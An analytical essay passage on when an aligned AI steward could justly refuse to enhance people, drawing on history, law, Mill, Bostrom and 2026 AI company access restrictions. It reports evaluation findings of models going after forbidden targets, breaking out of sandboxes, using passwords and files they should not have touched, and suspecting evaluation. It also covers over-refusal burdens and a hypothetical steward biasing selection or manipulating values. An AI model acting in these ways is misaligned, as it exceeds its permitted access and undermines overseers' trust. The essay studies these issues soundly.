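The protections mostly appeared together, so these cases can't show which of them did the most good. The enslaved had none of them, and the NPT's members have most of them. South West Africa comes closest to showing the effect of outside review alone. Outside bodies ruled emphatically against South Africa's conduct, but the rulings made little difference for nearly two decades. Outside review can establish that a restrictor is in the wrong, but someone else still has to enforce the ruling.

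Agreement to the NPT also did less to justify its restrictions than it might appear to. Allies pressed some governments to sign, and the offer of civilian technology tempted others. The CSIS companion piece also describes members whose new leaders regret what their predecessors signed but think leaving would draw too much attention. If most people voted today to accept a steward's limits on enhancement, the woman might be in much the same position, as would anyone born later.

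The cases differ more sharply in whether the people restricted also benefit. Enslaved people gained no security from the literacy laws, which were meant to protect others against them. A country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours do the same, so it gets something in return. The woman would be more like the country. If the steward were right about the danger, refusing enhancement to other people would protect her too. She would lose that benefit if the steward refused her alone while enhancing people it favoured.

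Most of the anger at the NPT comes from the conduct of the states that kept their weapons. A steward that told people to wait while its own abilities kept growing would invite the same criticism. It might answer that it had to grow to keep everyone safe, but the nuclear states say much the same about modernising their arsenals. Goertzel's Nanny, which is not allowed to change its own intelligence rapidly, would at least share some of the restraint.

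Iraq could leave its mandate when others judged it ready, while an NPT member can leave on three months' notice whenever its own government judges that its supreme interests require it. The NPT's rule protects members if the treaty comes to work against their interests, but it also let North Korea leave and build a bomb. A steward guarding against an irreversible catastrophe could hardly let anyone opt out on such short notice. It would have to let people out when others judged them ready, as with Iraq, using published tests of readiness. Namibia's history shows why it matters who decides whether a person has passed.

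### Human restrictors and a steward

Everyone who imposed restrictions in these cases had human motives. Slaveholders lived off the labour of the people they kept illiterate, and South Africa wanted neighbouring land. An aligned steward would by definition lack such motives, so these cases may make restriction look worse than it would be under one. They are a better guide to what a steward that only appeared aligned might do, and to what an aligned one would have to do differently for people to tell the two apart.

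The gap in ability was also different. Enslaved people couldn't read largely because the law and their owners kept them from learning. Article 22 treated the peoples of Africa and the Middle East as immature without a good measure of maturity. A steward's advantage over the woman would be real and enormous, so the steward might be right that she wasn't ready. But enslaved people and the Namibians could judge for themselves that they were being wronged, while the woman might not be able to.

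The three cases are also not a representative sample. They are famous partly because they are disputed, and few historians study restrictions that ended on time. Cities have lifted many quarantines once an epidemic was over, and nobody accuses them of having used the plague as an excuse. To estimate how often restrictions end as promised, a researcher would have to select them by how they began and then track what happened to every one.

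## How AI companies now limit what their systems give people

No steward exists to decide who may become more capable, but since the spring of 2026 two companies have been deciding who may use the full abilities of their AI systems. To protect other people, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, refuse some requests from ordinary users but grant the same requests to customers they have vetted.

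Most of the limits concern computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skill. Someone has to find a flaw in a program before anyone can fix it, and the surest proof that a flaw matters is an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. An AI that finds flaws and writes exploits would help both a hospital's security team and a gang that wanted to hold the hospital to ransom.

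### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities by its published Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra was its first model to do so.

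Astra scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have been trained on the answers, so its staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In trials run by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

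OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders later. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts written to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and looks for patterns of abuse afterwards, which gives it a chance to notice each attempt. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

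OpenAI also treats the model itself as a possible source of harm. After agents running one of its security tests broke into another company's systems, it paused some training for two weeks and held back its larger training runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. In a later test that imitated the incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI's pause was brief, but the nuclear powers have seldom limited themselves as much in return for other countries' restraint.

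### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, and released it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned a release in February and delayed wider access for four months to build protections against misuse.

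Since June, Anthropic has sold each model of this class in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the September release, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for customers Anthropic has approved. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an article on the news site Help Net Security, reports that Fable blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.

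Approval for one field does not seem to give access to the other. The software vendor IntuitionLabs, quoting the September system card, notes that Anthropic restricted biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses even in Mythos 5.1, and made exceptions through a separate, invitation-only programme for life scientists.

Fable's limits block particular requests, as act limits do, but for the user they are narrow capacity limits. A classifier usually can't distinguish someone who wants to break into her own company's network from someone who wants to break into a stranger's, so it blocks the whole category regardless of intent. Vetting brings the limits closer to act limits, since a verified customer gets the ability and Anthropic monitors how she uses it.

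Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also set a limit during training, keeping some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, at about the level of its Opus 5.5 model. Anthropic can't lift this limit by approving a customer, because the model never acquired the extra skill. This limit on the model's capacity is the nearest any company has come to a steward's ban on building a rival.

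### Who gets in

| Version | Who can use it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Full ability, except that an older model answers high-risk cyber requests and most biology research |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Fewer safeguards in the approved field |
| GPT-6 Astra | General users | Full ability, with refusals and monitoring for cyber misuse |
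| Daybreak Blue | Defenders approved by OpenAI | General models with cyber safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Defenders with separate approval | Models trained for security testing, including GPT-6 Cyber |

The Italian publication Atom Heart Magazine lists the conditions for Daybreak Red in *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. A company must prove its identity and eligibility, accept limits on what it may do and whom it may let in, and pass a review of its plans and security practices. Individual researchers can join only by invitation and need identity checks, suitable professional standing, a signed legal statement and a physical security key. Anthropic reorganised its own programme into three levels of access in October, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that access to Mythos through Glasswing focuses on organisations that protect critical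 infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

These conditions mostly verify a person's identity and check whether a thief could steal her access. They do little to test whether she is kind or wise. The companies rely on tracing powerful people rather than on the moral improvement that Persson and Savulescu hoped for. Being traceable deters someone with a career and a passport to lose, but it would work less well on an enhanced person who no longer feared the people tracing her.

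### Whether outsiders can check the danger

The stated danger here is unusually easy to check, because other people can confirm a flaw in a program. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a partner body reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the people who maintain the software had assessed 88 of the resulting findings and confirmed 95% of those as real. The maintainers could do this without being as capable as the model. Much of what the companies publish has not yet been confirmed this way. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped write exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. It also cites a security outlet's caution that no outsider had verified the results.

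Governments and independent testers can also examine the models. The UK government's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The institute added that real systems often have further protections, so the test may overstate the danger.

But the companies decide which testers to invite. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. The institute was back for the 5.2 models, along with METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and a third tester. A check that the company imposing the limits can skip for one release is weaker than the annual reports that mandatory powers owed the League of Nations.

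Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Published evidence at least gives critics material to examine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the November system card at length, and in one heading of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about a category of risk from autonomous AI.

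### How the limits have loosened

Both companies have relaxed their limits several times this year. OpenAI did so in August, when many defenders were running into frequent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the two Daybreak levels OpenAI introduced and a model that answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing. In November, OpenAI replaced that model with GPT-6 Cyber. In graded runs without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted targets 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

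In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, with drops of roughly 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. It says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that its classifiers have become better at recognising harmless requests. But blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more dangerous requests, so checking the claim would require knowing how many dangerous requests now get through.

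Anthropic has also said that the limits can only gain time. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, Anthropic predicts that within 6 to 12 months many other companies will have models like Mythos Preview, and that some might release them without safeguards. It plans to let defenders fix as much as possible first. OpenAI gives a similar reason for Daybreak in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. This approach paces access according to who receives it, and it fits the earlier calculation, in which delay lowered the total risk far more if people used the time to improve defences.

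Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs" in the Firefox browser. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. A browser in which one model finds few bugs may still have many that the next model can find. A steward could likewise overestimate its safeguards if it had tested them only against people less capable than the woman would become.

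### The dispute over motives

The companies profit from some of their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards selling defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A firm benefits from the alarm when it announces a dangerous new capability and then sells vetted customers the means to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The limit on AI research skills may also serve the companies' commercial interests, since those are the skills a competitor would most like to buy.

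Distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another model's answers, raises a similar question about motive. Anthropic works hard to prevent it, and copying threatens a company that sells the original. Amodei has said he doesn't consider distillation a serious commercial threat and worries more about copies that keep the dangerous abilities without the protections. Either concern would lead to the same policy, so the policy isn't evidence of which one motivates Anthropic.

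Cases where safety and profit conflict are more informative. Anthropic delayed a model it could have sold. In June it announced that it would keep customers' prompts and answers for 30 days to spot new kinds of attack. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's prediction that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success". Customers did object, and OpenAI offered eligible customers a service with no retention. In November, days after first selling shares to the public, Anthropic changed the rule so that business customers could keep the data on their own cloud services. Anthropic's software still scans the data there, but the company sees only an alert. The new rule kept the 30-day retention and the monitoring and removed the part that customers had most reason to dislike, though a cynic could call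 it a retreat under commercial pressure.

Critics also complain that access depends on nationality and connections. A US export order cut off some versions of Mythos in June. The American firms Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version, while ENISA lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. R&D World reports that the programme for life scientists also began with selected US organisations. By November OpenAI was supplying ENISA and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and it has backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that are short of money. The subsidies don't help capable amateurs who haven't been invited.

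These limits also burden honest researchers. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would pass questions about biology, chemistry and security to an older model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) calculates from Anthropic's own figures that cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on a test of general computing tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the system worked against the older model that takes over when the safeguards trigger, which, if true, means the safeguards made some users less safe.

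The companies mostly concede that their limits hinder legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would slow or stop some of it, including defence, and promised to adjust them. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative at first. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August cut the number of biology questions passed to the older model by roughly 85%, which suggests that the first version had blocked many questions unnecessarily.

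### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Tyrants have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. An AI that did their work would remove that check, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether someone is gaining it by a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping one party gain outsized power would be good for the world, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

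Anthropic also asks Claude not to acquire unauthorised power, and is wary of giving any AI high-stakes power that people could not take back. An aligned steward with worldwide enforcement would have that kind of power. By these standards, good intentions alone would not make its position legitimate.

Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to generally favour a person's choice when she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself. But Anthropic says some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one in a million of the people asking could use the answer to harm others. This rule treats each reply as a policy towards everyone who might send the same message, which makes sense because Claude usually knows almost nothing about the person asking. A steward that had known someone for years would have much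 less reason to treat her as a random member of that group.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec starts from the principle that humanity should control how people use AI. OpenAI rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or people's participation in civic life. It also forbids the models to adopt goals of their own, such as gathering resources, avoiding shutdown, increasing OpenAI's revenue, or enforcing laws and morals on their own initiative. Because of the last prohibition, a model that followed the Model Spec could become a steward only if people gave it the job.

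Neither company sets a rule for an AI that could enhance people but declines to. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. In tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used passwords or files it should not have touched in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic built about five months later, did so in 3.1%.

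### Where the comparison with a steward breaks down

Companies that limit a tool, under law and in competition with one another, differ from an aligned AI that limits what people may become. The people who make the companies' policies are no cleverer than many of their critics. A researcher whom Fable refuses keeps every ability she already had, and she can ask a colleague, apply for access to Mythos or try a rival's product. The uplift she misses can also be measured, as the trials with beginners in biology showed, whereas nobody has measured what a thousandfold enhancement would do.

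Governments also have authority over the companies. The export order showed that a state could take away access that Anthropic wanted to give, and a state could presumably also demand access that a company wanted to refuse. No such authority would exist over a steward unless somebody set one up and the steward kept obeying it.

A steward that had banned rivals would also not face the competitive pressure to loosen its limits that Anthropic has faced. Anthropic changed its data rule within about five months, working with more than 100 customers who could have gone elsewhere. It also expected rivals to match its models within a year, which made any permanent refusal pointless. The steward might still relax its limits as it got better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones, as Anthropic says it has done.

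## When a restriction would be justified

With no competitor or government to turn to, the woman could only ask the steward to justify its answer, and she would need a standard for judging its reasons. Philosophers and courts have developed such standards for governments, and there is little reason to hold a steward to a lower one.

### Mill and the sale of poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to protect other people. It may advise, persuade or avoid her for her own good, but no more. This "harm principle" would stop the steward from refusing the woman for her own safety. Mill also held that someone who loses a job or an exam place to a better candidate has no right to protection from the disappointment, unless the winner used force or fraud. So the steward couldn't refuse the woman just because her neighbours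 would find it hard to compete with her.

The principle clearly allows some security limits. Mill thought that anyone who sees a person preparing a crime may step in to prevent it, and an act limit does no more than that. But the woman is not preparing anything. She would merely be capable of harm, and Mill gives no general rule about capability alone.

Mill's closest example is the sale of poisons. He thought a ban would be right if people used poison only for murder, but they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes. He rejected requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, because getting one would always be expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a register in which the seller writes down the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. The register would barely inconvenience honest buyers but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

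Mill distrusted the prevention of crime more than its punishment because, he wrote, almost anything a person is free to do could fairly be described as making some crime easier. This is especially true of intelligence, so a guardian that could restrict whatever made crime easier could restrict all learning.

But a register deters only people who can be caught afterwards. It works against a poison that kills one household, but not against a plague that leaves no one to investigate or a person who can always evade investigators. Mill accepts that a probability of harm to others can justify interference, but says it does not always do so. He does not say how probable or grave the harm must be before society may limit a person's abilities rather than her actions.

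Two of Mill's other examples suggest how he might have approached enhancement. He would let the law punish drunkenness only in people who had already committed violence while drunk. He opposed limiting the number of beerhouses to keep temptation away from workers, because everyone would suffer for the few who drank too much. He thought such a policy treated workers as children who had to be restrained until they were fit for freedom, and he would accept it only after every effort to educate them for freedom had failed. Withholding enhancement from everyone because a few would misuse it looks like the policy he opposed, except that those few might be able to end civilisation.

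### The test that courts use

Many constitutional courts decide whether a government may limit a right to protect the public by using a proportionality test that the Supreme Court of Canada set out in 1986 in *R v Oakes*. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes a British judge's version, which has four requirements that lawyers call legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right, the measure must be rationally connected to the aim, there must be no less intrusive measure that could have achieved the aim without unacceptable compromise, and the benefits must outweigh the harm to the people whose rights the measure limits.

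No constitution gives anyone a right to become a thousand times more capable, but courts protect people's control over their own bodies and their freedom to deal with willing partners. Withholding enhancement would restrict both, because it would also bar the woman from enhancing herself or paying a clinic to do it.

According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the Canadian case law, whoever limits a right must justify the limit on the balance of probabilities. Courts expect scientific evidence if it exists. If it doesn't exist and nobody could produce it, reason and logic may be enough. A steward could argue from logic alone for restricting a thousandfold increase, since nobody has ever had one. It would have less excuse for doing so with a gain of 30 IQ points, because it could hold a lottery among volunteers and compare the crimes committed by winners and losers.

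### Aim and suitability

Canadian courts are suspicious of vague aims. The aim must be the government's real one, held when it adopted the measure, and not just the measure described in other words. By that standard, "safety" would be too vague an aim for a steward, and "preventing people from becoming too powerful" restates the restriction. "Preventing anyone from releasing a pathogen faster than vaccines can reach the people exposed" would be specific enough. Keeping its own lead would not be enough unless the steward could name the protection that depended on the lead.

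Suitability is usually easy to show, because the government needs only a reasonable basis for supposing that the measure may help. The law in *Oakes* still failed this test. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Oakes Case (R v. Oakes)* explains that the law presumed anyone found with an illegal drug intended to sell it. The Court saw no rational connection between having a small amount and being a dealer. Withholding enhancement because a capable person is assumed to be dangerous would rest on a similar inference, and studies of crime mostly suggest the opposite.

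A steward would also fail if it refused the woman but allowed the same danger elsewhere, for instance by selling AI tools that let beginners do what it feared she might do. It would need a reason for refusing her that didn't apply equally to people it had already enhanced. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). By five votes to four, it overturned a 2009 order that stopped Britain's financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank that the government had linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The majority held that the risk came from banking in general and that the government hadn't justified singling out one bank from others like it. The four dissenting judges thought ministers deserved more latitude on national security.

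### Necessity and the gentler options

Necessity is the hardest requirement to judge. Withholding will nearly always seem the safest option, because people who never become more capable can't misuse new abilities. If a steward could reject every slightly less safe option, it could justify any refusal. Canadian courts partly avoid this problem. They don't require a government to accept a less effective measure, but a gentler alternative can count as equally effective without matching the chosen measure exactly, as long as it would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". The government should also give evidence for why it passed over equally effective, gentler measures. The steward would have seven gentler measures to consider.

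Act limits would burden the woman the least. They guard against harms that the steward can recognise in time, but they may not stop accidents or disguised plans, and they require surveillance. In their paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann favour automatic monitors that show people nothing unless somebody meets a criterion that everyone agreed on beforehand. An early attempt was Thinthread, a system at the US National Security Agency that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections. A steward could promise the same privacy, but it might drop the promise just as quickly in an emergency.

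Enhancing people in steps, with a review after each one, guards against surprises, including changes in a person's values, because each mistake is small and the steward can stop before the next one. But a reviewer can always delay the next step by asking for one more study. Peterson and colleagues, discussing how to divide ownership of resources in space, suggest giving people some of their share immediately and releasing the rest over time through a trust, as wealthy parents do for young heirs. An ordinary trust releases the money at ages fixed in advance, so the trustees can't keep postponing payment because they think the heir is immature. A steward could likewise release modest enhancements on a fixed schedule and keep its discretion over large ones.

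Enhancing defenders first lowers an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 10,000 enhanced defenders worked for ten years before anybody else was enhanced, and each had the earlier example's 1 in 100 million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they would add a risk of about 0.1%. If their work then halved every attack's chance of success, the risk from a million enhanced people over a century would fall from 63% to 39%. But defenders need the skills of attackers, as the AI companies found with computer security. Defenders who enjoyed being the only enhanced people would also have a reason never to declare the defences ready.

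Pairing cognitive with moral enhancement lowers the chance that an enhanced person tries to do harm. A tenfold reduction would cut the same 63% to about 10%, but it would not prevent accidents or honest misjudgements. Whoever designed the moral enhancement would also decide what counted as moral. A steward that regarded trust in itself as a virtue could gradually turn critics who volunteered into admirers, and each would sincerely say that she had improved. The woman could reasonably insist on a narrow change that people of almost every outlook would welcome, such as a stronger aversion to killing.

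The steward could instead select recipients. Since a small minority commits most serious violence, careful selection might remove much of the danger while placing little burden on everyone else. Mill would have licensed beer sellers in a similar way, by requiring someone to vouch for their conduct. But selection would also give the steward power. Suppose a million people apply, half of whom support the steward and half of whom criticise it. If it accepts 1.2% of its supporters and 0.8% of its critics, it enhances 6,000 supporters and 4,000 critics. No individual critic could prove that she had been treated unfairly, yet supporters would outnumber critics by three to two among the only people able to check the steward's work. Drawing lots among everyone who passed a basic test would leave less room for favouritism, though the steward would still write the test.

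If the steward opened access to everyone at once, no small group could use a head start to rule the rest. Simultaneous access would also remove a reason for war. Peterson and colleagues describe this danger with a new defence system: if one side might finish first, the others have an incentive to attack before it does, even if nobody wants a war. They recommend that everybody deploy at the same moment but see no simple way to make rivals wait, which a steward could do. However, nobody would have tried the enhancement first, so a hidden flaw would reach everyone, and the number of people able to cause a catastrophe would jump at once. Simultaneous access therefore suits small gains that researchers have already tested.

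Dividing power among many overseers guards against the steward's mistakes and ambitions. Peterson and colleagues argue that anyone able to make a single dominant AI benevolent should use that ability to set up many AIs that restrain one another. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers were trying to prevent tyranny more than to design an ideal government. They accept that its checks and balances make government slower and less efficient, but think this is worthwhile. If three overseers each had a 5% chance of misjudging the woman's case, and two had to agree, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 0.7%. But this assumes that their errors are independent. If the overseers were three copies of the steward, the chance would still be 5%. Overseers also tend to protect the people who help choose them. The Constitution's checks left slavery and the literacy bans in place for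 more than 70 years.

The steward could also combine these options. It could offer everybody a small, tested enhancement at the same time, then offer a larger one to defenders, followed by people chosen by lot, who would accept act limits in return. Several overseers would decide when to move to the next step. A steward that still preferred withholding would have to identify a danger that got past all of these protections. It might be able to do so for the thousandfold increase, since a single irreversible act could defeat them all, but it would find this much harder for an increase of 30 IQ points.

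### What a year of delay is worth

If no less restrictive measure would work, the remaining question is whether the restriction's benefits outweigh its harms. Courts seldom decide a case on this question alone. The Canadian guide lists only one measure that met every earlier test but failed this one. The question matters more for a steward, because everyone's life could be at stake.

Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left have 320 billion years of life between them. If delaying enhancement makes a catastrophe that would kill everybody one percentage point less likely, the delay saves an expected 3.2 billion life-years. Suppose each year of delay also deprives every person of benefits worth a tenth of a year of life. The loss is then 0.8 billion life-years for each year of delay, so a four-year delay loses as much as it saves.

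Both figures are guesses, and the break-even point is very sensitive to them. If an enhanced year were worth twice as much as an ordinary one, each person would lose a full life-year for every year of delay, and the break-even point would fall from four years to about five months. It would fall by the same amount if the delay reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. As with pacing, delay reduces the risk only if the steward uses the time to make enhancement safer.

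The calculation looks different for the woman alone. If she had a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing everyone, the expected loss would be 3,200 life-years a year, equivalent to the deaths of about 80 people with 40 years left to live. Her enjoyment of being enhanced could hardly outweigh that, but the benefits of her work might. A researcher a thousand times more capable than any alive could plausibly save 80 lives a year, unless the steward had already cured the diseases she would have worked on.

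A court wouldn't simply add up life-years in this way. It would also consider how severely the measure affects the person, because otherwise it could lock up anyone whose absence made her neighbours slightly safer. But judging each case only on its own would also be a mistake, because it would allow a million tiny risks without considering their combined effect.

### Counting future generations

The four-year answer includes only people alive now, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. The table repeats the calculation with eight billion people alive at any time and the same loss of a tenth of a life-year per person for each year of delay.

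| Who counts | Life-years at stake | Saved by cutting the risk by one point | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 320 billion | 3.2 billion | 4 years |
| Everyone over the next 1,000 years | 8 trillion | 80 billion | 100 years |
| Everyone over the next million years | 8 quadrillion | 80 trillion | 100,000 years |

In every row, the break-even delay is a tenth of the period that counts, so a longer future justifies a longer delay, almost without limit. A delay of 100,000 years would be permanent for the woman and everyone she would ever meet. If the delay reduced the risk by ten points instead of one, the break-even delay would be the entire future, and even an endless restriction would meet the break-even test.

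Balance alone therefore rules out permanent restriction only if the lost benefits are large enough. If unenhanced people would forever lead lives half as good as they could have been, the restriction would have to reduce risk by at least 50 percentage points to make up for it. But the steward would estimate both the risk and the loss, and people below parity would struggle to dispute either estimate.

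### Bostrom on waiting for superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does a similar calculation for when to launch a superintelligence. Considering only people alive now, he assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

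He then lets the risk fall as safety research advances. In his simplest model, the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀ (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that launching today kills everyone, s is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Suppose the initial risk is 20%. If safety work halves the risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about two and a half years, by which time the risk is about 3%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months, because waiting reduces the risk so little. In most of his models, the best delay is between a few months and a few years.

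Bostrom's answer depends on how many people die while they wait, and an aligned steward might already have stopped most of those deaths. In his formula, the best wait grows without limit as the death rate before launch (m₀) falls towards the rate after it (m₁). He finds that a lower death rate before launch lengthens the best delay, though it needn't become extremely long if life after the launch would be much better, people care somewhat less about the distant future and safety keeps improving. A steward that had ended ageing could therefore take more time over enhancement than Bostrom would allow with superintelligence. But as in his argument, the delay would have to do some good to be justified.

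Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy, and that very long delays can be best if future people count and the delays reduce the risk of extinction. His model also treats superintelligence as a single launch that affects everybody. The steward can instead enhance one volunteer, watch what happens and then decide about the next, so it rarely has to choose between enhancing everyone now and enhancing nobody yet.

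### Conditions for an acceptable "not yet"

To justify a restriction, the steward would first have to name a specific danger, including who could cause it, by what means, and which safeguard would fail. "Someone a thousand times more capable could release a pathogen that our detectors would miss" is specific enough for others to examine. Naming the danger also helps set the limits of the restriction. This danger would not justify refusing someone a better memory, or refusing a thousandfold increase to someone who agreed to live somewhere without access to pathogens.

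The restriction would also have to be the least restrictive means of preventing that danger. The steward should be able to list the milder options it considered and explain why they would fail, both individually and combined. If it could safely allow a tenfold increase, it should allow that now and refuse only larger increases.

The restriction would need an end date or a testable trigger. A date is easy to check, but the danger might still be there when it arrives, whereas a trigger can be tied to the danger itself. Similarly, in Bostrom's model with safety tests, the best policy launches sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly. But a trigger that nobody can meet makes the restriction permanent, so the steward should say what it is doing to meet the trigger and how much progress it expects by when. Bostrom also describes how delay can continue without any bad intention, as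 people decide "not today" each time the date comes round. He thinks competition would usually end this, but he worries about it more where a single dominant actor controls the timing, as a steward would.

Finally, someone other than the steward would have to review the restriction regularly and be able to end it. Under the British law behind the bank case, for example, an order lapsed after 28 days unless Parliament approved it, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. The Supreme Court still ruled, by six votes to three, that the government should have let the bank put its case before the order took effect. Refusing the woman without a hearing would be harder to excuse, because she asked openly and the steward would gain nothing by surprising her.

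A reviewer also needs to see the evidence. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a system for detaining and deporting non-citizens on security grounds, partly using evidence they never saw. According to the Asper Centre's *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, the Court accepted that national security was a pressing aim but found that the system restricted people more than necessary and denied them the chance to know and answer the case against them. Thwaites, in *Process and Substance*, notes that the Court upheld the system subject to procedural changes and left the legality of indefinite detention for later cases. If the steward's forecast contained instructions for a weapon, the steward could similarly withhold it from the woman but show it to a reviewer acting on her behalf.

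Automatic expiry would be risky if the danger were irreversible and the reviewers had disappeared, as the League of Nations did. The steward could let limits on modest enhancement lapse unless the reviewers renewed them, and keep limits on the largest increases until the reviewers, or a successor named in advance, had ruled on them. Even so, no generation should be able to make the arrangement permanent. Mill thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because a person can't use her freedom to give up all her future freedom. A vote to accept the steward's limits for ever would also give up the freedom of people not yet born.

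## How to tell a security reason from a pretext

A self-serving steward could appear to meet all those conditions. It could name a plague that its detectors would miss, list the gentler measures it had considered, publish a trigger and appoint reviewers. The woman still couldn't follow its forecast, and she would have no expert to ask, because if the steward refuses to enhance anyone, nobody will understand the forecast much better than she does.

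### Guardians and wards

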